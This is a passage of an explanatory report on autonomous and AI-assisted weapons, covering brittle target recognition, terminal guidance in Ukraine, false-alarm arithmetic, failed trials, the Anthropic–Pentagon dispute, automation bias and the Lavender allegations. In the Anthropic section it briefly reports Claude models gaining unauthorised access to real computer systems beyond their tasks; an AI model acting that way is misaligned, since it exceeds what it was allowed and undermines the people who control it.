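The other source of evidence is war games, including one by the research organisation RAND discussed in the section on the use of force. War games can show how officers expect to behave when machines act quickly, but the players and designers have to guess how future software will respond.

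Some kinds of automation carry much less of this risk. A Phalanx gun that shoots down an incoming missile hurts nobody on the other side, so it gives the enemy's software little to respond to. The danger rises when a system is also allowed to fire at the ship or aircraft that launched the missile. A military could automate interception, where seconds matter most, and still require a person to approve any shot at the launcher. Waiting for approval would delay the strike, and the launcher might escape.

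## Brittle behaviour: how machines fail outside familiar conditions

Software that shoots down missiles in seconds, or guides a drone after jamming has cut its link, must correctly classify what its sensors detect. It may do this well in summer but fail badly in the first snow. Engineers use the term brittleness for a sharp loss of performance when conditions differ from those they built or trained the system for.

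Other failures can look like brittleness. A detector that mislabels one vehicle in ten in all weather is inaccurate, but a commander who knows the error rate can plan for it. A drone whose motor burns out has broken down, and one that an enemy soldier shoots down has been lost to enemy action. These failures also need different remedies, since a sturdier motor will not help a detector trained only on summer pictures.

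A machine can be brittle without any AI. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) gives the example of the X2 drone, which the American company Skydio designed to US military requirements from the early 2010s. American forces then expected to fight in places like Iraq and Afghanistan, where they met little jamming, so the X2 used fixed radio frequencies. In Ukraine, Russian jammers cut its communications and shortened its range. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times and used what they learned in a newer model.

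### Why recognition software fails

Developers build a detector by showing a neural network many labelled pictures and adjusting it until its labels match theirs. The network learns whatever patterns separate one label from another, which may include the background. If nearly all the training pictures of tanks show them in green fields, the detector may be worse at recognising a tank on snow or in a street. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman similarly describes the software as comparing camera images with stored examples, without an operator's understanding of the situation.

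According to CSIS, Ukrainian companies deliberately train small models on small datasets because such models run on cheap chips and developers can retrain them quickly. However, a small dataset presumably covers fewer kinds of scene. Fog, rain, snow and darkness also reduce what an ordinary camera can record, however good the software is.

The enemy creates unfamiliar scenes on purpose. Both armies put out inflatable tanks and fake guns, and hide the real ones. CSIS lists decoys among the main problems for recognition software, but also says the software spots decoys that fool the human eye. Both can be true, since a model trained on last month's decoys may catch them until the enemy changes the design.

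Real targets change as well. Crews fit armoured vehicles with metal screens and rubber to stop drones (Small Wars Journal, 2026), and a vehicle covered in these may look little like it did in a photograph from 2022. Developers therefore have to keep retraining their models on new pictures from the front. An army at peace has no such pictures, so its detectors could be out of date on the first day of a war.

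A detector can also report high confidence when it is wrong. Suppose its only labels are tank, truck and car, and its camera passes over a combine harvester. The network gives each label a score, say 4, 1 and 0. Software commonly turns such scores into percentages by raising the number *e* (about 2.72) to each score and dividing each result by their total. The results here are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the detector reports a tank with 54.6 ÷ 58.3 = 94% confidence. That figure shows only that "tank" fits much better than "truck" or "car", and does not measure whether the object is any of the three.

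In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental US Air Force target detector that failed in unfamiliar conditions. Its developers had trained it on images of a single missile taken at a slant. When the Air Force tried it on images of several missiles taken from almost directly above, it was right only about 25% of the time, while its reported confidence was about 90%. Simpson blamed the training data. The detector is now old, but few public examples show so clearly how much a change in conditions can reduce accuracy.

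### Losing the link or misreading the scene

A remote operator can usually tell a harvester from a tank, but only while the video feed is working. Ground robots in Ukraine typically travel at up to 15 kilometres an hour, so a mission on long supply routes can need hours of unbroken control. Their operators switch between radio, fibre-optic cable, aerial relays and the Starlink satellite network. If the video cuts out, Bidochko writes, the robot may be stranded in a crater or on an exposed road. Since mid-2026 Russia has been jamming the frequencies Starlink terminals use, and even without jamming, Starlink often can't carry a continuous video stream from an armed robot.

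An autonomous machine keeps going when it loses the link to its operator, but nobody can then correct it if it mistakes a flooded crater for a puddle. Such a mistake usually destroys no more than a supply robot and its load, but a weapon that selects its own targets may attack a bus by mistake.

Terminal guidance is a compromise between the two. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a module with a camera and a small computer, which CSIS prices at $50 to $100. The pilot flies the drone until the target appears on the screen, then flips a switch, and a red square appears around it. One algorithm tracks the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. Russian jammers that protect a single valuable vehicle typically reach 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot 500 metres away can lock on before the video fails.

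The software also helps against moving vehicles. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that their video and commands can lag by two or three seconds. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers 22 to 33 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering towards a place the truck has already left.

A person picks the target while the video still works, so the software only has to follow it, which is much easier than what an autonomous weapon would have to do. The software can still lose the target. A simple tracker searches each new frame for the patch of pixels most like the last one, and when a truck drives into the shade of some trees, the best match may be a bush. The pilot may also be unable to call off the attack. At 90 kilometres an hour, a drone needs 20 seconds to cover the last 500 metres, long enough for someone to walk up to the truck.

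The benefit of guidance depends on how often the link fails. In the invented example below, a pilot hits the target 60% of the time with a working link and never without one. A guided drone hits 75% of the time once the pilot has locked on, whether or not the link then fails.

| Chance of losing the link on the final approach | Hits by the pilot alone | Hits with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 75% |
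| 30% | 42% | 75% |
| 80% | 12% | 75% |

The same module multiplies the hit rate by 1.25 in the top row and by more than six in the bottom row. It will disappoint an army that buys it for a quiet sector, but it may be essential under heavy jamming.

### Does guidance raise hit rates to 80%?

CSIS reports that autonomous guidance raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%. It calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, though a rise from 10% to 80% would be eightfold. Its evidence is that several people from Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed with the figures. Some of those companies presumably sell autonomous guidance, and CSIS gives no count of launches and hits.

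The starting figure is open to dispute. CSIS itself says that small, cheap FPV drones succeed 10–15% of the time for most operators and 30–50% for highly skilled ones. For a highly skilled operator, a rise to 70–80% would multiply the success rate by between 1.4 and 2.7. Small Wars Journal puts the typical effectiveness of FPV drones at 20–50% and warns that the data are fragmentary.

The result also depends on which missions are counted. A drone operator who served in Ukraine published his own statistics in War on the Rocks. His unit hit the intended target in 43% of its sorties, but the rate fell to between 20% and 30% when he included missions it had to decline because of weather, technical problems or interference. A study that used the lower figure for ordinary drones and counted only completed launches for guided ones would show a large improvement even if guidance did nothing.

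Early results from AI guidance were poor. In 2024 Breaking Defense found no measurable effect from either side's AI drones after more than four months at the front, and cited an analysis suggesting that Russia had switched off the AI guidance on its Lancet drone.

Newer figures are more encouraging, though all of them come from small samples or interested parties. Preliminary data from one brigade showed hit rates rising from 20% to 80% with The Fourth Law's module, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025). DroneXL also reports that the module leads to between two and five times as many successful missions. In another trial, all of the first ten launches hit, according to a Le Monde report relayed by RBC-Ukraine. A module that hits 75% of the time would hit ten out of ten in about 6% of such trials, so this result could come from a very good module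 or a fairly good one that had some luck.

In 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry said that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of the year. This is a count of hits, so it would also rise tenfold if units launched ten times as many guided drones at the same success rate.

Guidance seems very likely to help a good deal where jamming or hills cut the video on the final approach. The 70–80% figure may well be right for large vehicles in good light, but nobody has published the launch records that would confirm it. A hit also does not always destroy the target. Guided drones usually come down within what operators call a "reasonable" radius, which is good enough for a trench, but they may miss the weak part of a tank's armour.

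### When most objects are civilian

An autonomous weapon searching for rare targets faces the same problem of false alarms as the Patriot batteries in Iraq. Suppose a drone searches an area with 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military. Its detector finds 95% of the military objects and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

- Correct alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False alarms: 9,900 × 0.02 = 198
- Share of alarms that are correct: 95 ÷ (95 + 198) = 32%

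About two thirds of the alarms are false, even though the detector is working properly. Near the front, where most vehicles belong to an army, a much smaller share of its alarms would be false. The table below compares the two places and adds a case of brittle behaviour, in which snow lowers the detection rate to 70% and raises the false-alarm rate to 10%.

| Invented case | Military objects | Civilian objects | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
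|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear area | 100 | 9,900 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Rear area in snow | 100 | 9,900 | 70 | 990 | 7% |
| Front line | 9,000 | 1,000 | 8,550 | 20 | 99.8% |

A manufacturer that tested this detector only at the front could truthfully advertise that 99.8% of its alarms were correct, but a commander who then used it to search roads in the rear would mostly attack civilians.

Even in the rear, though, the detector is useful as a decision-support system. An analyst would have to check 293 alarms instead of 10,000 objects and would miss only five military ones. The danger comes from letting the weapon fire on an alarm without that check. The rear is also where a link to the operator is hardest to keep, so the military case for autonomy tends to be strongest in the places with the most civilians. According to an expert quoted by UNN, Ukrainian units already use AI to select and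 recognise targets in long-range strikes on Russian supply lines, because the operator is too far away to control the whole attack.

### One fault across a fleet

A tired pilot may misidentify more vehicles than a detector does, but different pilots tend to make their mistakes at different times. Suppose 1,000 pilots each make one attack a day, with a 2% chance of picking the wrong target. They will make about 20 mistakes a day, and nearly always between 10 and 30. A commander would see a steady problem and could deal with it.

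Now suppose 1,000 autonomous drones run the same software, which picks the right target except in one unusual kind of light that occurs on 2% of days. The average is still 20 mistakes a day, but the drones make none on 98 days out of 100 and 1,000 on each of the other two. An army could use them for a month without seeing a mistake and conclude that they were safer than pilots.

Real cases fall between these extremes. Light varies across a country, so identical machines may not all fail at once. People who share a training manual or a database can also all make the same mistake, as the reviewers of the school in Minab did. But copies of one program offer little protection against each other's faults. If a second drone checks a target identified by the first and both run the same model, the second will often repeat the first's error.

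An enemy can exploit this. Once Russian crews find a camouflage pattern that defeats one copy of a model, the pattern will work against every copy until the developers retrain the model. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software partly to stop Russia from studying captured drones. Using a variety of systems also helps, and the Ukrainian army uses more than 70 with AI or computer vision to strike targets. These systems may be less varied than they appear, since CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers often build on the same kinds of open-source vision software.

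One large advantage of shared software is that developers can correct a fault across the whole fleet with an update, whereas an army has to retrain its pilots one at a time. But the update can also introduce a new fault everywhere at once.

### Failures in trials

The best-known recent failures involve American drone boats. In July 2025, during a US Navy test off California, one boat stalled and another hit its side and flew over its deck into the water. Weeks earlier, an autonomous vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention. Jeans, who reported both incidents for Reuters in August 2025, cites a source who blamed human error and software failure, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the separate software meant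 to control them.

Saronic and BlackSea, which made the two boats in the collision, declined to comment, as did the Navy. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the vessels. L3Harris said it "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of its product.

Another naval exercise went wrong with boats that relied on Anduril's Lattice software. Crews towed boats to shore overnight, finishing at nine in the morning. According to a November 2025 Wall Street Journal article quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software's configuration immediately. The Navy said the exercise had been handled safely. When Reuters reported failures of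 Anduril's Altius drones, the company called them "isolated examples" from hundreds of tests and said the Altius had logged over 2,000 hours, but it gave no success rate, according to DroneXL (2025). Anduril told Reuters that it pushes its systems to the limit to learn from the results.

That is a reasonable defence of failures in testing, since a company that never saw any would probably be testing too gently. It is weaker if the same faults appear once soldiers depend on the machine.

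The reports about Helsing's HX-2 attack drone are harder to interpret. A Ukrainian document recorded hits in five of 14 cases (36%), according to an investigation by the German newspaper Die Welt, relayed in Militarnyi's *WELT*. The main causes of failure were technical, such as unstable video and a touch control that forced operators into risky manoeuvres. According to a German defence ministry presentation from November 2025, seen by Bloomberg and summarised by Kyiv Post, only 25% of the drones managed to launch in frontline tests, and they lacked the components for their AI functions, including terminal guidance. Helsing replied that the information came from an unverified internal document (The Defense Post, *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders*), and a spokesperson told the German broadcaster DW in January 2026 that the first results of its tests at the front were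 "encouraging".

In a later exercise in Lithuania, the HX-2 hit 15 of 17 targets, or 88%, according to razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania*. Two equally good sets of drones would very rarely differ this much by chance. But Helsing may have improved the drone in the meantime, and its operators in Lithuania were not under attack.

Only the Air Force's detector is a clear case of brittle recognition. The boats seem to have failed mainly because of badly connected software and human error, and a drone with no AI components is not evidence that AI is brittle. Stories about failed "AI weapons" often concern ordinary engineering faults, which companies usually know how to fix. Brittle recognition may be more common than the public record suggests, because a drone that misreads a scene and crashes leaves little evidence of the cause.

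### What tests can show

In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a government-backed defence technology group, tested terminal guidance on drones from seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. A company passed if it scored two hits in up to three attempts. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase, according to its report *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*.

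Three attempts are too few to judge any one module. A module that hits half the time has a 50% chance of passing, and one that hits only 30% of the time still has a 22% chance. The result for the group is more informative. If all seven modules hit only half the time, six or more would pass in about 6% of such tests, so most are probably better than that. The ministry's account does not mention jamming, decoys or bad weather, the conditions likely to make brittle software fail.

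Showing that a system rarely makes a serious mistake takes many trials. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If *f* is 1%, this chance falls to 5% after about 300 trials. So a developer needs about 300 trials without a failure to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to be as confident that it is below 0.1%.

Those trials are evidence only for the conditions in which they took place. Four seasons, three levels of light, five kinds of weather, four kinds of terrain, ten types of vehicle and three kinds of camouflage make 7,200 combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take over two million trials. Developers don't need that many, because success in drizzle is some evidence of success in light rain, and they can also use simulations. But they have to guess which conditions resemble each other, and they can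 guess wrong. The Air Force's change of camera angle probably looked minor beforehand. Developers should also repeat at least some of the tests each time they retrain a model, which is difficult when the enemy's countermeasures change every few weeks.

An army can reduce the problem by limiting where the machine may act. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports a Swedish test in which a drone chose and bombed a target but relied on a map that a person had drawn. Such limits let developers test thoroughly for one small area instead of the whole world, but a school bus can still drive into that area.

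### When the machine endangers its own side

A supply robot that stalls on an empty road has still kept a soldier out of danger. But soldiers are at risk again if the troops in the trench run out of water and someone has to carry it to them, or if a crew goes out to recover the robot. Difficult terrain makes such failures more likely, and Ukrainian robots that do well on test ranges often first meet their hardest ground in combat. A battalion will suffer less from these failures if it has kept enough people and vehicles to cover for stalled robots instead of sending them elsewhere.

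Armed machines can also attack their own side. Both armies in Ukraine use vehicles of Soviet design, so a detector that correctly identifies a tank may be unable to distinguish a friendly one from an enemy one. An expert quoted by UNN gives the example of a drone that flies 200 kilometres by itself, suffers an error on the way and becomes a threat to friendly forces or civilians. Older, simpler software has already killed friendly aircrew in the Patriot case. Remote operation also carries this risk, because hundreds of drones crowd the same frequencies. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces told CSIS that Ukrainian jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones, and Small Wars Journal warns that crowded frequencies increase the risk of units hitting their own side.

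Soldiers are most exposed when their lives depend on a machine working at a particular moment. The Fourth Law hopes to build sentry drones that would wait in front of a trench, scan the sky and take off by themselves to destroy incoming FPV drones. If the sentries miss an incoming drone in heavy fog, it may kill soldiers who might have taken cover had they been keeping watch themselves. An oversensitive sentry would destroy the brigade's own returning drones. Developers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, but snow or an unfamiliar drone could increase both.

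The safest response to a lost link therefore depends on the machine. A robot carrying a wounded soldier should probably keep driving, because stopping could kill him. An armed robot that can no longer tell friend from enemy should usually stop firing, even if that leaves a gap in the defences.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

President Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products followed a dispute that was partly about whether the most advanced models were reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 26 February that the company would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons (Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*).

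He calls partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy" and accepts that fully autonomous ones may prove critical. But he says the most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to run fully autonomous weapons, which would therefore put American troops and civilians at risk. He adds that such weapons could not be trusted to show the judgement of trained soldiers without safeguards that do not yet exist. He also says that Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability and that the Pentagon did not accept.

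According to Amodei, the Pentagon said it would sign contracts only with AI companies that agreed to "any lawful use". It threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to force Anthropic to remove the safeguards. Amodei called the last two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards* reports that Pentagon representatives had by then asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin to document how much they relied on Claude, a first step towards the label.

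The demand is mainly about who decides. An elected government is responsible for the country's defence, and it has reason not to let a supplier veto a lawful weapon, especially one it might need at short notice. Amodei agrees that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not to companies. But a model can work badly even when its use is lawful, and Anthropic may know about faults in its product that the government has not found.

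Amodei's statement gives no failure rates, so outsiders cannot check his claim about reliability. It also concerns large general-purpose models as they were in February 2026, and these have improved since. Anthropic has reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. These models exceeded the limits of their tasks, which a commander would have at least as much reason to fear in a weapon as misreading a picture.

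The claim is not an argument against terminal guidance, which runs on small vision models in cheap modules and leaves the choice of target to a person. Wood and colleagues warn against treating both as simply "AI". In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard describes what exists there now as "task-level autonomy", such as automatic tracking and assisted navigation. Even among fully autonomous weapons, the reliability required varies a great deal. A system that shoots down missiles over open sea rarely encounters civilians, while one that hunts for fighters in a town encounters them almost constantly.

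## Human judgement in the use of force

Even if a detector never confused a harvester with a tank, a commander would still have to decide whether to destroy a particular tank. The decision might depend on an ambulance parked beside it or a crew climbing out with their hands up. Correctly identifying the target is only part of an attacker's legal duty. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them.

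### What judgement contributes

Much of judgement is reading context. A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a mine or mending a water pipe, and he looks the same on video either way. A soldier who has heard that the village lost its water yesterday has a reason to wait and see what the man puts in the hole.

Weighing harm to civilians is harder to reduce to a rule. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but the two have no common unit. Software may estimate that twelve people live beside a bridge, but whether destroying the bridge justifies endangering them depends on what the attack would achieve at the time. It may save a town if an enemy column is about to cross, but achieve nothing if the column crossed the night before.

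Soldiers also sometimes spare people they could lawfully kill. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, wrote of an enemy soldier running along a trench and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot, because a man in that state seemed to him more a fellow creature than a fascist.

A person can refuse an unlawful order. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred Vietnamese villagers. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and a group of survivors, told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked the group, and had the villagers flown out. Most of the soldiers on the ground obeyed their officers, so refusal is a weak safeguard. It gets weaker when an attack needs fewer people. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of refusing to take part in a massacre. If it takes 100 soldiers, the chance that at least one refuses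 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. If three people can launch a swarm of autonomous weapons, the chance is about 14%. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, but real soldiers influence one another. One refusal also seldom stops a massacre, though the person who refuses can be a witness to it.

Someone must also answer for an attack afterwards. An officer who may have to explain a strike to a court has a reason to consider it more carefully beforehand. Sparrow objects to autonomous weapons because nobody may deserve the blame for what the weapons do. Armies can reply that they already hold commanders responsible for things that others did. This reply is convincing when a commander sends a weapon into a crowded market, but less convincing when the weapon makes a mistake no one could have foreseen.

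A person can approve an attack without judging it. To judge it, people need some information that does not come from the machine, enough time to use that information, and real freedom to refuse. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003 approved the shot with little time and almost no independent information.

### The surrender near Kharkiv

A July 2025 robot attack in the Kharkiv region that ended in a Russian surrender complicates the case for removing the operator. Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won’t* quotes the account Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade posted at the time. FPV drones and ground robots carrying explosives struck the Russian fortifications. Another robot was approaching the wrecked dugout when the survivors announced that they were surrendering. According to other accounts, they held up a handwritten sign. The Ukrainians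 did not detonate the robot, and aerial drones led the prisoners to Ukrainian lines. The brigade, which had an interest in publicising the episode, says it used no infantry and lost nobody.

The distance made restraint cheap, since the operator risked only a robot by waiting to see whether the sign was a trick.

International law protects a soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, provided he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. An autonomous weapon sent to destroy the dugout could have respected this only if it had:

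- looked for people, although its target was a fortification;
- read the sign or understood a gesture;
- judged that the sign applied to these soldiers at that moment, and that nobody behind them was reloading;
- had something to do other than explode.

Reading the sign is probably the easiest of these. The best general-purpose AI models can read handwriting and describe a scene, although the cheap chips on most frontline machines run much smaller models. Judging what the soldiers in the dugout are about to do is harder. Taking them prisoner also required people to guide them across a battlefield and make sure other Ukrainian units did not shoot them on the way.

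An army could make surrender easier to recognise by publishing a standard signal, and Ukraine has issued instructions for surrendering to a drone. But soldiers under attack may not remember the instructions, and an enemy will learn any signal that reliably stops the weapon. Pretending to surrender in order to attack is a war crime, but some soldiers would probably try it against a machine.

Suppose a weapon approaches enemy soldiers 1,000 times, and they surrender in 20 of those approaches. If it recognises 95% of surrenders, it still attacks surrendering soldiers in one approach. If it also wrongly detects a surrender in 5% of the other 980 approaches, it stops 49 times for soldiers who are still fighting. Commanders would complain about those 49 cases, and the simplest way to satisfy them is to make the weapon require stronger evidence of surrender, which would also make it miss more real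 surrenders.

A person at the controls can look at an enemy soldier and decide whether to spare him, but this does not guarantee mercy. When the school in Kupiansk collapsed in February 2026, a Ukrainian pilot killed the Russian soldier who crawled out. The law allowed this if the soldier could still fight and had not surrendered, but not if his wounds had left him helpless.

### How judgement weakens in the loop

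Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) divide it into errors of omission, when people fail to act because the software gave no alert, and errors of commission, when they act on its wrong advice. The Patriot crew made an error of commission. If staff overlooked the school in Minab partly because they expected Maven to flag old intelligence, they made an error of omission.

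Better software can make people worse at catching its mistakes. Kahn and her colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people were worse at this when the software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. After 200 correct suggestions, checking the next one feels like a waste of effort. Suppose software makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 suggestions and reviewers catch 60, so 40 get through. An improved version makes 20 mistakes, but the reviewers have relaxed and catch only two. Far fewer mistakes now get through, 18 instead of 40, but nearly all of the protection comes from the software. If the enemy then finds a way to fool it, the reviewers will be little help.

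People can also trust software too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected this under extreme stress. The American investigation supports at least part of this account, as it found that the system's data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was diving.

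Lack of time makes automation bias worse. A reviewer with only a minute or two tends to check what is quick to check, such as the coordinates, instead of what is most likely to be wrong. As with the school in Minab, extra time helps only if reviewers consult something other than the record in front of them.

Skills also fade when people stop using them. The clearest recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied Polish doctors who check the bowel for precancerous growths. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found growths in 28% of examinations. Once they were used to it, they found growths in only 22% of the examinations they did without it. The study was not a randomised trial, so the patients in the two periods may have differed. But an analyst who rarely has to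 pick a vehicle out of raw video could plausibly lose skill in the same way, and would then be less able to notice when the software is wrong.

Operators can also pay less attention to each machine as they control more of them. Defense One reports that an FPV pilot can currently fly only one drone at a time in general, and that ground robots need constant attention because they navigate poorly by themselves. Ukraine wants one operator to oversee a whole fleet. Max Maslii, a Ukrainian air force captain, expects people to mostly put drones in the right place, maintain the systems that manage them and turn them on.

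That would require fewer operators, but it might have changed what happened at the dugout. Suppose one operator watches ten robots, looking at each video feed for 30 seconds in turn, and the Russians hold up their sign for 30 seconds. The operator would have about a one in five chance of seeing the sign at all. Software could alert the operator to a possible surrender, but then the software would have to recognise surrender, which the person was kept in charge to do.

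### Experiments on automation bias

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how readily people follow advice about a military target. They recruited about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of their wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten real rounds, in which they had seven or ten seconds and could not see the whole aircraft. In most rounds, a supposed teammate then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. The researchers presented the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested and trained or still in testing. They chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

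Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, people who knew least about AI switched about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among those who knew a little more and fell to 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Participants also switched more often in harder rounds. They followed a well-tested human slightly more readily than a well-tested AI, but followed an AI still in testing more readily than a human still in training.

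Switching was not necessarily a mistake, because participants got an average of only 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who does little better than guessing has good reason to follow an adviser with "extensive testing and training". The advice was right only about half the time, but nobody told the participants that. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who defers to AI than of how much harm results from deferring.

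Kahn and colleagues repeated the study in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which a careful look was enough to find the right answer. When the AI gave wrong advice, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and views of AI. The cadets switched answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians switched about equally often for both.

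The actual difference between the cadets and the civilians may be even larger, because wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the civilians 52%. If they did as well in the real rounds, wrong advice misled the cadets in about 11% of the cases where it could have (8.3 ÷ 77) and the civilians in about 35% (18.2 ÷ 52).

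The paper's result for algorithm aversion is much less convincing. It reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials and civilians in 45%. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four ninths of those rounds, which makes about 524 trials. The paper counts 516, so it apparently includes trials in which the AI merely agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected its advice.

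The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is encouraging but tentative. It rests on only 20 errors by cadets, and the civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The researchers do not claim to have shown that military training caused the difference. They cite other surveys in which military participants trusted AI in theory but were cautious about how to use and oversee it, though survey answers may not predict behaviour on duty. Kahn and colleagues call their experiment the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Little is known about how experienced officers would behave after reviewing several hundred real targets.

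### Lavender

The best-known allegation that people approved targets without judging them concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published a report by the journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, about a system called Lavender. They said the software scored people in Gaza on how closely their data resembled that of known militants, and at one stage marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. Staff had checked a sample and found the software was right about 90% of the time. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and that the main check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women fighters.

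If these figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not militants. The check could have found few of them, even if it had lasted an hour, because a civilian man the software had wrongly marked would pass it.

The Israeli military denies using an AI system to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It describes the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and says that analysts must examine each target independently. Part of this disagreement may be about words, since a database that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants would do much of what the officers describe. The rest is about what analysts did in practice. The military's rule does not show that analysts followed it, and the officers spoke anonymously about their own experience, which may not have been typical.

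Citing a later investigation by The Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues write that the reports of reviews lasting only seconds, the most quoted detail, were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were prepared to accept.

That would be a different kind of failure. Suppose software that requires a high score produces 1,000 names, of which 50 (5%) are wrong. A commander who wants more targets lowers the required score and gets 4,000 names, of which 480 (12%) are wrong. An analyst who approves those names is following policy, and training him to resist automation bias will not change the policy. Kahn and colleagues themselves warn that procedures telling staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants can do harm even if no individual is biased. According to Abraham's sources, commanders also accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths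 in a strike on a low-ranking militant. The military says that it assesses each strike individually. If the sources are right, people made a bad decision about how much civilian harm to accept.

The army could settle much of this by publishing how many names its reviewers rejected. For example, if 100 of 1,000 names are wrong and reviewers reject only 20, they approve at least 80 wrong names, however long each review takes.

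### Would machines behave better than soldiers?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that people who worry about machines should pay more attention to how soldiers behave. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which fewer than half agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect. He argues that a machine would not panic or seek revenge, and that because it would not need to protect itself, it could hold its fire until the target was confirmed. People under stress often fit new information to what they already expect, and Arkin thinks software could avoid this. Robots working alongside soldiers might also report crimes that they would otherwise cover up.

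Arkin thinks such machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. He does not claim that they already exist, and he has supported a moratorium until they can meet that standard. He also wants them to be able to refuse an unlawful order. This ability would partly address the worry about three people launching a massacre, provided they could not disable it.

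Some of his points support remote operation at least as well as autonomy.

| Arkin's point | Remote operation | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody shoots first out of fear | Yes, if the operator is safe | Yes |
| No anger or revenge | No | Yes in the weapon, but not in its commander |
| It can wait for a clearer view | Yes, while the link works | Only if it recognises a reason to wait |
| It can record what happened | Yes | Yes |

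The strongest argument for autonomy is that software does not act out of anger or revenge. Software that attacked only military vehicles would have spared the civilians whom Russian pilots hunted in Kherson province, but only if the pilots' commanders had wanted to spare them. Defense One reports that Russia's Lancet drones find their targets at the end of their flight by comparing camera images with stored maps, and that this works well enough because Russian forces care less about hitting the right target. A less careful army can use autonomous weapons sooner than a more careful one, so the first to be widely used may not be the kind Arkin has in mind.

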